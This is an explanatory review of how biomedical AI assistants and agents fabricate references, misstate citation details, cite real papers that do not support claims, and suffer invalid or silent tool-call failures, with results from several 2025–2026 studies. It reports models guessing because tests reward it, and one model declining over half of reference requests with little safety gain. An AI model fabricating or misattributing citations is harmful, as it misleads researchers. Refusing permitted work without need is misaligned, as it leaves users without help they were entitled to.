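# Hallucinated citations and invalid tool calls in AI systems for biomedical research

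## How biomedical research assistants cite papers and call tools

A biomedical research assistant is any AI system that people use to find, analyse or write up biomedical evidence. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Some assistants are plain chatbots, while others search the literature, query databases of genes or clinical trials, and run analysis code before they answer. Their output tends to look like ordinary scientific prose, with references and numbers, but it can be wrong in ways that human authors seldom are. An assistant can produce a hallucinated citation, which is a reference to a paper that does not exist, or an invalid tool call, such as a request that a database cannot execute. These errors, and several that are harder to spot, come from the way the systems produce text and pass requests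 to other programs.

### The systems in use

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on any subject, and most can search the web. Medical search products such as OpenEvidence answer clinical questions from the published literature and attach references. A tool collection is a library of programs that other developers' models can call. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, which had more than 2,700 scientific tools as of July 2026, including database searches, machine-learning models and laboratory instruments.

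Some assistants are agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling a tool or running code and reading the result before deciding on the next step. According to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), Biomni combines 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, and more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific (*Kosmos*, 2025). It takes a dataset and a research objective and runs for up to 12 hours, alternating data analysis with literature search. Each statement in its final reports cites either a paper or a notebook of code, and outside scientists who checked a sample found most, but not all, of the statements accurate. An average run reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code, which is more than anyone is likely to read to check a report.

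The line between chatbots and agents depends partly on how they are defined. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, describes a spectrum: a chatbot that only responds to a prompt, a model that consults documents first, a model that calls calculators and databases, and an agent that plans and carries out a series of actions. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, don't count a system as an agent if it searches once and then answers, because it neither breaks the task into steps nor revises its approach based on what it finds. For citations, it often matters more whether the system searched before answering. The same chatbot can search for one question and not for the next, and the two answers may look alike.

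### How much biomedical writing involves AI

AI leaves more traces in a published paper when researchers use it for writing than for searching or analysis, because language models favour certain words. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used those words to estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025, and 77% from 2025 as a whole, showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. The sample was about 1.2 million English-language papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts.

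They started from 379 words, "delves" and "potential" among them, whose use had jumped by 2024. For each word they fitted a straight line to its frequency in 2018–2022 and extended the line to 2025. That gives *p*, the share of papers one would expect to contain the word if people still wrote unaided. Let *q* be the share that really does contain it, and β the share of papers written with some AI help. Since at most all of the AI-assisted papers can contain the word,

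β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Half of all abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%, had AI help. Counting papers that contain any word from a well-chosen set gives a much tighter lower bound than counting a single word. Holzwarth and colleagues used the highest bound that stayed statistically stable as their estimate. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the known answer.

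The main weakness is the straight-line extrapolation, which becomes less reliable each year. People may also pick up the chatbots' vocabulary or avoid it on purpose. The 89% includes both papers with one polished paragraph and papers that a chatbot drafted from end to end. When Holzwarth and colleagues looked at 255-word passages instead of whole papers, the December figure was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. These figures don't measure how many authors let a model choose their references.

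### Closed-book references and retrieved ones

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. It then picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which doesn't involve looking anything up.

Suppose a user asks for a reference on statins and stroke, and the model answers closed-book, meaning from what it learned in training, with no search or database access. It generates a surname common in that literature, then a title worded like those of cardiology trials, a journal that publishes such trials and a plausible year. If the paper is famous, its reference appeared many times in the training text, and the most likely token at each step is probably the correct one. If the paper is obscure, the most likely tokens may come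 from a blend of many similar references. The model generates both references the same way, and they look equally credible.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply missing references without looking anything up. When the output named a real paper, the journal and year were usually right, but the author list was wrong far more often. Wrong lists typically had the correct first author followed by invented co-authors. This is probably because a title helps narrow down the journal and period but gives almost no information about the fourth author. It gives even less about the PubMed number, and one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

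With retrieval, software fetches documents or records at the time of the question and places them in the model's input. The model can then copy the true title, authors and identifier, which is far easier than reconstructing them. But the model still writes the answer token by token, so it can miscopy a digit or add a reference that was in none of the records. In a stricter design, the model marks which record it is using, and ordinary software prints the reference from that record. Topaz and colleagues similarly suggest that retrieval should supply the full record rather than leave the model to complete it. Even a perfectly copied reference can be attached to a sentence that the paper does not support.

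### Identifiers, and what it means for one to resolve

An identifier is a code that points to one record. Three kinds come up constantly in biomedicine.

The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and gives each record a PMID, a number of one to eight digits such as 10097079. The library does not reuse a PMID, even after deleting the record. The publisher usually supplies the record's DOI, or digital object identifier, which looks like 10.1016/j.cpr.2005.02.002. An NCT number identifies a clinical trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. The site's *Glossary of Common Site Terms* defines it as a unique code for each registered study, made up of the letters NCT and eight digits, such as NCT00000419.

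An NCT number leads to a trial's registration, and the trial may not have results yet. The National Library of Medicine adds the number to a paper's PubMed record when the paper is devoted entirely to announcing the trial or reporting its results. A trial can have several such papers or none.

An identifier resolves when following it leads to a record. According to the DOI Foundation's *DOI® Resolution Documentation*, a server looks up the DOI, finds the web address stored with it and redirects the reader's browser there. If the server has no such DOI, it shows an error page. The DOI Foundation's handbook chapter *Resolution* explains that a DOI identifies the paper itself rather than its location, so the publisher can update the stored address if the paper moves.

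An identifier can resolve and still point to the wrong paper. PubMed holds tens of millions of records, numbered largely in sequence, so a made-up PMID within the range already in use will usually match a real paper. A made-up DOI is more likely to fail outright, because publishers choose their own strings and most possible strings are unassigned. A sound check must therefore confirm that the identifier leads to the paper named in the reference. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as verifiable only if its title matched a real indexed paper and at least one identifier resolved to that same paper.

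### The agent loop and the parts of a tool call

A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a database or run a program itself. As Ahn explains, the model in many agents writes a structured request, called a tool call, and a separate program, called the harness, carries it out. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues with another request or an answer.

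Before any of this, the model needs to have a description of the available tools in its input. In ToolUniverse each description contains the tool's name, an explanation of what it does and a schema. The schema lists the inputs the tool accepts, with the type of each (text, number, list) and whether it is compulsory, and it also lays out the structure of the data that will come back. A call then has two parts, the name of a tool and its arguments, which are the values for those inputs. For an imaginary tool that looks up genetic variants, it might read:

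`{"name": "find_variants", "arguments": {"gene": "LDLR", "limit": 100}}`

ToolUniverse checks the arguments against the schema before it runs anything. If a required argument is missing or there is text where a number belongs, it returns an error message to the model, which can try again. The check doesn't catch a call that is correctly formatted but wrong. For example, LDLR and LDLRAP1 are different genes, both involved in inherited high cholesterol, and a schema that specifies "text" accepts either one.

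*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) traces a tool call from the agent through a wrapper and an API to the underlying database. The wrapper is a small program that translates the model's call into the form a particular database expects and returns the reply, often trimmed. The API (application programming interface) is what the database's owners provide for other programs to use, and it may offer less than their website does. The database has its own gaps and conventions. Information can be lost at any of these layers while the call still appears to succeed, and Singh and colleagues found this happening when they audited tools in ToolUniverse.

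### One question, from request to cited sentence

A researcher might ask an agent which variants of the LDLR gene cause familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that brings very high cholesterol from birth. LDLR is much studied, so the model could write a fluent answer from its training alone, and its first mistake may be to do so without searching. It may also misjudge the question by confusing variants that cause the condition with variants that are associated with it. Causation is a stronger claim than association and requires different evidence.

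Even if the agent searches PubMed, its query may be too narrow and miss papers that use an older name for a variant. The search may also return only titles and abstracts, while the evidence on a particular variant is in a table in the full text.

Next the agent turns to ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record how they classify variants, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). The call may be invalid because it names a tool that does not exist or leaves out a required argument, in which case the agent normally sees an error. A silent failure is worse, because the call appears to succeed but returns incomplete, altered or ambiguous data without warning. For example, ESearch, which other software uses to search PubMed and its sister databases, returns only the first 20 record numbers unless the request specifies more, according to the manual from NCBI, the National Library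 of Medicine's biotechnology centre. NCBI's sample reply lists 20 record numbers out of 255,147 matches. The reply includes the total, so a careful agent could notice the gap, but a wrapper may pass on only the 20 numbers. ClinVar lists thousands of LDLR variants, so the agent could then report "the variants" after seeing only 20.

The agent now writes code to keep only the disease-causing variants and saves them as a table. Files that an analysis produces, such as this table, are called its artefacts. A plausible filter that keeps every row containing the letters "pathogenic" runs without an error but produces the wrong table, because it also keeps variants that ClinVar labels "conflicting classifications of pathogenicity", on which laboratories disagree.

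Finally, the model writes the sentence, which might give the number of pathogenic variants and cite a reference. The number may differ from the one in the table because the model generates this sentence the same way it generates all its other text. The reference may have a title that matches no existing publication (a fabricated reference), or it may belong to a real paper but list the wrong authors, year, journal or identifier (a metadata error). A reference with correct details is still a non-supporting citation if the paper concerns a different variant.

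The agent may also retrieve the right records, cite them correctly, and state a true conclusion, yet have drawn that conclusion from its training. Such an answer lacks evidence grounding, meaning it would have been the same had the records been different. Inspecting the finished sentence won't reveal this. It might do no harm for a gene as well known as LDLR, but it could for a variant that laboratories reclassified last month.

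### Who checks the answer

Simple rules can catch some of these errors. Software can test whether an identifier resolves and whether the title it leads to matches the citation. Topaz and colleagues did their matching this way, without a language model, and had people review each candidate match. Judging whether a paper supports a sentence requires reading, and experts are slow and expensive. Many evaluations therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output, often using a reference answer or the cited text.

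*BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing biomedical agents, uses both methods. For questions with a structured answer, such as a number, a fixed rule scores first. If the rule marks the answer wrong or cannot find one in the expected format, an LLM judge checks the response, because strict matching would reject 0.55 where the key has 0.545. This is sensible, but the judge can only correct answers wrongly failed by the rule, because it never reviews those that passed. Wu and colleagues also point out that the choice of judge shifts the reported accuracy, so they use a single judge throughout. This makes the scores comparable with each other, but checking that they are correct requires comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

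## References that do not exist or carry wrong details

A fabricated reference and a metadata error can look the same on the page, but a reader can tell them apart by searching for the title. If only the details are wrong, the reader will find the paper and can correct the entry. If the reference is fabricated, the search will find nothing, and the sentence that cited it has no support. A refusal to give a reference because no reliable one can be supplied is unhelpful but doesn't mislead the reader.

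Researchers distinguish fabrication from error in different ways, and this alone changes the published rates considerably. Some count any cited paper missing from PubMed as fabricated, although it may exist elsewhere. Others count every fault as a "hallucination", so a mistyped page number counts the same as an invented clinical trial.

### Why models invent references

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models invent facts because they learn rare facts poorly and because developers train and select models with tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

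The argument about rare facts concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The model can also be used to classify statements, by accepting those to which it gives more than a set probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the model writes freely, its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying an even mix of true and false ones. It classifies spellings well because they follow patterns, but does badly on a stranger's birthday, because nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones unless the training text contained it.

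For facts with no pattern at all, they derive a lower bound. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text, and *E* the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If there were a billion examples about birthdays and 20% of them were one-offs, the two middle terms would come to about 0.01, so a model with a negligible δ would be wrong at least 19% of the time. The one-offs matter because when many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

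This account fits references fairly well, since thousands of papers cite a landmark trial, while a small case series may appear in one reference list or none. It fits best for details that are close to arbitrary, such as co-authors and PubMed IDs.

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors. Real text contains errors, including published fabricated references, which a model could repeat. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory defined a fact by its presence in the source documents, with no separate notion of truth, so a fabricated reference in those documents would count as a fact. But copying does not seem to be the main source of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 passages that had contained a fabricated reference when published, and the references the models produced bore little resemblance to the published fabrications.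 The average similarity of the titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

The bound also applies only to a model that has just finished pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, so the bound alone does not explain why models continue to guess.

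Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to the way tests are scored. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing, which is better than abstaining unless *p* is zero. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

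This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's fabrication it causes. Measuring that would require comparing two otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules.

### The test of 26 models

Topaz and colleagues published the broadest measurement of these errors in biomedicine in September 2026. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, from cardiology to public health, and replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. They then asked 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and PMID or DOI. They ran the models in April and July 2026 without web search, using two versions of the prompt several times each, and obtained 24,518 usable responses.

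They searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title counted as a candidate match if its similarity to an indexed title was at least 0.90. Similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two titles, so two 100-character titles can differ in about ten characters. A person then checked each candidate, because titles this similar can still belong to different papers. They sorted every response into one of four categories.

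| Category | Rule | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Title matches a real paper, and a PMID or DOI resolves to it | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match | Title matches a real paper, but no identifier resolves to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | Title matches no paper in the four indexes | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 409 | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference may still have the wrong journal, year or authors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. That leaves about 28% that named a real paper but got some detail wrong or left out the identifier, so metadata errors were about half as common as fabrications.

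The averages depend heavily on which models are included. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of responses with every field correct (54.6%), followed by GPT-5.5 (48.1%). Each developer's smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. The rate was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout, for example, and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Whether a model's weights were public mattered less. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, fabricated references 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

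The five models first released in 2026 did better than the full group, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every bibliographic field. Part of the improvement may come from more recent training text, which would contain more of the relevant papers. The results are still poor for anyone who wants to paste a reference into a manuscript.

### Why author lists fail most

Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Whether a reference to a real paper was correct therefore depended almost entirely on the author list.

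An author list is correct only if every name in it is correct. If a model got each name right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would get a list of six fully correct only 53% of the time. In practice, the errors were less evenly spread and mostly began after the first author. When other papers shorten a reference to "Smith et al.", they name only the first author, so a model has probably seen that name far more often than the fifth author's.

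The scoring rule also affects the figure. Topaz and colleagues accepted a shortened author list if the names given matched the start of the real list, in order. For a paper with eight authors, a model could pass by naming the first author and adding "et al.", but fail by naming all eight and getting only the last one wrong. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how many names they tend to write.

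Of the references Claude Opus 4.6 produced, 77.6% were verifiable, compared with 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7% of its verifiable references, and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%. A user who only clicked on the identifiers would have thought the two models about equally good.

### Refusals and the lowest fabrication rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, at 10.2%. It also declined 52.1% of the time, usually with the explanation that it could not give reliable bibliographic details. In the remaining 47.9% of responses, about one in five references was fabricated (10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%).

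Someone who sends 100 requests to Opus 4.8 can expect about 10 fabricated references and 52 refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that refused less than 3% of the time, would return 13 fabricated references from the same 100 requests. On these numbers, refusing so often did not make Opus 4.8 much safer than Sonnet 4.5, and it might have correctly answered many of the requests it refused. The comparison is rough because the number of runs and the passages covered varied between models.

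Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 14.9% of responses, and each of the other 24 models declined in fewer than 3%.

### Passages that may have no real match

In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was originally fabricated. Topaz and colleagues chose these passages to see whether the same context would lead to another fabrication, and added 19 passages with genuine references as controls. For some of the 50, there may be no real paper that fits the sentence. In those cases the honest response would be to give no reference, but the prompt asked for a complete one.

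The scoring reduces this problem because any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage, so a model could always have passed by naming a well-known paper in the same field. But these passages are probably harder than the average sentence in a biomedical paper, because a person or model had already failed to find a real source for them. Topaz and colleagues adjusted their estimates for models that had seen different proportions of the two kinds of passage, and the estimates changed little. That adjustment keeps the mix at 50 to 19, so it doesn't show what the rate would be on ordinary passages alone.

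The 55.4% rate therefore applies best to difficult requests made to models without search, and is less useful for predicting how many references in a typical AI-assisted manuscript are fabricated.

An easier task, in which a model can cite whichever papers it remembers best, does produce a lower rate. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three chatbots for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. They used the paid web versions of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026, with search switched off. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one. Of these, 28.3% were fabricated and 55.0% had at least one error. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

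The differences between topics give some support to the argument about rare facts. The fabrication rate was 50.0% for multimodal neuromonitoring, which has no large randomised trials, and 6.7% for blood pressure management after a brain haemorrhage, where trials have enrolled thousands of patients. However, subarachnoid haemorrhage had the second-highest rate, at 46.7%, although it is not an obscure subject. Each figure is also based on 30 references, and Seifi and Seyfi proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

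They also found that fabricated references lacked an identifier 54.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% of fully accurate ones. A missing PMID or DOI is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it is too weak a sign to rely on, because nearly half of the fabricated references did carry an identifier. In three cases, the identifier led to a real publication that the reviewers accepted as matching.

### What web search changes

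Search gives the model a real record to copy, and fabrication rates are much lower in systems that use it. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians asked six chat tools two literature questions, one about patient education and one about diets for patients with weakened immunity. The clearest case was OpenEvidence, a medical search product, which returned no fabricated references. The fabrication rates for the other tools, counting each distinct reference once, were 6.5% for Perplexity, 40% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 73% for Copilot and 81% for ChatGPT.

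The article appeared in October 2026, but the librarians collected the answers in August and September 2024, mostly from free versions. Several of the ChatGPT users had GPT-4o mini. The high figures are for products that their makers have since replaced, and they are mainly useful for comparing tools built around search with general chatbots of the same period.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), a more recent comparison about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra, found a similar result for OpenEvidence. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were verifiable, while DeepSeek fabricated 33% of its references and ChatGPT-4o 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned a guideline without details that anyone could check. Vague citations, like refusals, keep the fabrication rate down, but they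 are easier to mistake for evidence.

A literature search can be poor even when the references are real. Ettien and colleagues got about five references per prompt from most tools, with frequent repeats. They needed 44 prompts to get 42 relevant papers from Perplexity, while two simple PubMed searches found 41. The PubMed results also contained 93 irrelevant papers, so Perplexity may be quicker for someone who wants only a few good references. PubMed is the better choice for a systematic review, which has to find every relevant paper and let others repeat the search.

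General chatbots can now search the web too, but they don't do so for every question. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each asked the paid version of ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions in February and March 2026. Web search was available and triggered automatically, but the students did not record when it was used. Of the 2,736 references, 7.13% were fabricated. This figure may be slightly too high because a real study missing from PubMed counted as fabricated.

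Only 49.34% of the references were correct in all seven fields, and 8% of the answers contained no faulty reference. The fields most often wrong differed from those in the 26-model test. The PMID was wrong in 37% of references, the title in 31% and the page numbers in 27%, while the authors were wrong in 16%. Search results usually display authors prominently, which may explain part of the difference. Titles were often shortened, or combined from those of two similar studies, so a strict title match would have classed some of these errors as fabrications.

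Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, obtained much worse results from free chatbots. They supplied the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked five products for ten related references each, in July and August 2025 and again that December. They do not report search settings. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% were "complete misses", meaning that no identifier or link was correct and the reference was absent from the article's own reference list. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok-2 to 78.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A complete miss could still be a real paper if its identifiers were wrong and the article had not cited it.

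They also asked each chatbot to confirm its identifiers before they recorded the answer. The error rates were measured after that request, so it did not solve the problem. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether it helped.

| Study | Systems and dates | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, April and July 2026 | Off | 55.4% fabricated |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4, March 2026 | Off | 28.3% fabricated |
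| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, February–March 2026 | Available, use not recorded | 7.1% fabricated |
| Ettien and colleagues | Six chat tools, August–September 2024 | Varied by product | 0% (OpenEvidence) to 81% (ChatGPT) fabricated |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Five free chatbots, July–December 2025 | Not reported | 47.8% complete misses |

None of these studies ran the same model on the same questions with and without search. The drop from 27% for GPT-5.3 without search to 7% for ChatGPT-5 with search available is in the expected direction, but the two groups asked different questions in different specialties. Search also doesn't guarantee a sound citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chat agents took most of their cited links from search results, and that both these links and those from the model's memory included hallucinations.

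### Looking up the record after the model has written it

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, focused on metadata errors and tested a remedy. BibTeX is a format that reference managers use to store a reference as labelled fields. The researchers gave the title and first author of 931 real papers to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search enabled, and asked for the BibTeX entries. The models used web search for 97.4% of the entries.

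Across all entries, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries had no errors. Most errors were missing fields (10.1% of all fields), while 1.8% of fields had invented content. Medicine had the lowest accuracy of the four disciplines, with 77.7% of fields correct. Author fields were judged leniently, with 90.7% passing when only the first author's surname had to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, 79.6% passed.

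The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they search. That is plausible, but recent papers are also harder to find. GPT-5's training ended in October 2024, so it could not have remembered papers from either year, but its accuracy on AI papers still fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that drop to search engines not yet having indexed the newest papers.

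Their remedy is a small program, clibib, that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. They connected it in two ways. In the single-stage version, the model can call clibib while it searches and writes. The two-stage version works as follows:

1. The model writes an entry using web search, as before.
2. Ordinary software looks up the paper's record and checks that the titles share enough words.
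3. The model receives both entries, with no tools, and replaces its own values with those from the database wherever the titles agree.

The two-stage version raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. The single-stage version, which Rao and Callison-Burch could run only on GPT-5 and Claude, introduced errors into 4.8% of them. They attribute the difference to comparing two entries being easier than searching and revising at once.

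The two-stage version also had an advantage that a researcher with a doubtful reference lacks, because the software started its lookup from the benchmark's own record of the paper, which normally included the right web address or DOI. In the single-stage version, the model had to find the paper itself. With clibib, 69.2% of GPT-5's entries had no errors, compared with 46.1% before, while Claude's share went up by 17.4 percentage points to 70.4%. These gains are probably closer to what a user would see, though they may still be somewhat inflated because Rao and Callison-Burch used clibib to compile much of the answer key.

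A lookup repairs missing fields, such as volume numbers, far better than it repairs a wrong choice of paper. clibib's single-stage version corrected 49.2% of missing fields, 18.1% of invented ones and 14.9% of those that belonged to another paper. A wholly fabricated reference has no record to fetch, but the empty result is still useful if the software reports it and does not let the model's original entry stand, as the two-stage version does.

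### Letting the model decline

When no record turns up, the model should say that it has no reference to offer. Kalai and colleagues propose to make this worthwhile by changing how tests are scored and stating the rule in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence level. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

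*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

The journal version includes a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Abstaining lowered all four models' scores under ordinary scoring but raised them when errors carried a one-point penalty.

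The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the consistency check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Training can go further than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Changing the reward changed how often the models guessed, which is some evidence for Kalai and colleagues' account of the cause.

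It is less clear how well a consistency check would work on references. Ettien and colleagues saw few invented references come up twice, and such a check can catch that kind of disagreement. But the real references also varied a great deal between users, so the check would reject many good ones. It would also miss any error the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that look for agreement between answers.

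Permission to abstain helps some models much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented bacterial species and could answer "NA" if they did not know. The share they classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. These figures don't carry over directly to citations, because recognising an unknown name is easier than judging whether one remembers a reference correctly.

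The wording of a request may also matter. Seifi and Seyfi told their chatbots to avoid fabrication, but also to return exactly ten references per topic. Asking for up to ten references, and saying that fewer or none will do, at least removes the requirement to reach a fixed number.

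## Real papers that do not support the claim

Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, an AI agent wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited PMID 34407296. That PMID belongs to a real paper, but the paper is an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports the case from the log of an actual run. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text.

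A non-supporting citation points to a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for. Researchers who study human authors call this a quotation error, and use "citation error" for metadata errors. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024) describes quotation errors as more harmful than citation errors because people find them hard to detect.

The vaccine example is close to a metadata error, since the agent named one study but gave another study's number. Looking up the trial by name would have fixed it. But a reader who follows the link finds nothing about vaccines, and Jeong counts the citation as non-supporting.

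### Why checking that the paper exists is not enough

An existence check looks up an identifier to see whether it has a record. It doesn't use the claim, so the result is the same whether the paper supports the claim, contradicts it or concerns another disease. Comparing the cited title and authors with the record also catches a PMID that belongs to a different paper, but an accurate reference still passes when the paper doesn't support the claim.

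The problem is worst for PMIDs, because a made-up PMID usually belongs to a real paper. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions from memory and cite their sources in seven formats. They then used Med-V1, a small model trained for this task, to check whether each paper's title and abstract supported the claim. When they asked for bare PMIDs, every citation led to a PubMed record, but the paper did not even partially support the claim in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5.

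With ordinary written references, such as Vancouver or APA style, only 45% to 83% of citations could be matched to a paper. Among those that matched, the share that did not support the claim was lower, at 43% to 56%. Ranking the formats only by whether the cited papers exist would therefore have put the format with the highest unsupported share first.

Claude Opus 4.6 did little better in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Without retrieval, it supplied 577 PMIDs for 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Of these PMIDs, 15.3% were relevant and 78.9% belonged to unrelated papers.

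### The OpenBioRQ audit

An agent that searches PubMed has the true PMID in its input, so it should do much better. Jeong tested this in June 2026 with OpenBioRQ, a set of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions. They come from papers, trial registries and bodies that publish research priorities, such as NICE, which writes guidance for the English health service. Jeong chose unsolved questions because a model can answer a solved one by repeating the expected source. The agent has to find its own evidence, using ten search tools over up to ten rounds.

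The citation audit covered GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three models with public weights. Jeong first checked whether each of their 4,863 citations led to a record. About 35 (0.7%) did not, which is far below the fabrication rates of models without search. GLM-5.1 was the exception, with only 84.7% of its identifiers real. Most of the identifiers it invented were trial numbers supplied from memory.

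Jeong's first count of fabrications was more than ten times too high. The script recorded papers as missing when databases temporarily refused lookups because it had sent too many requests. The corrected script distinguishes failed lookups from nonexistent records and retries the failed lookups. Anyone who checks references automatically could make the same mistake and greatly underestimate an assistant's reliability.

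In the second step, the language model GLM-5.1 read each claim with the title and abstract of the cited paper and judged whether the paper supported the claim, partly supported it or did not support it. Jeong counted only the last group, 15.9% of the real citations, as non-supporting. When Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different developer, judged the citations again, the figure was 10.6%.

| Model that wrote the citations | Real citations | Supporting | Partly supporting | Non-supporting | Non-supporting, Opus 4.7 as judge |
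|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

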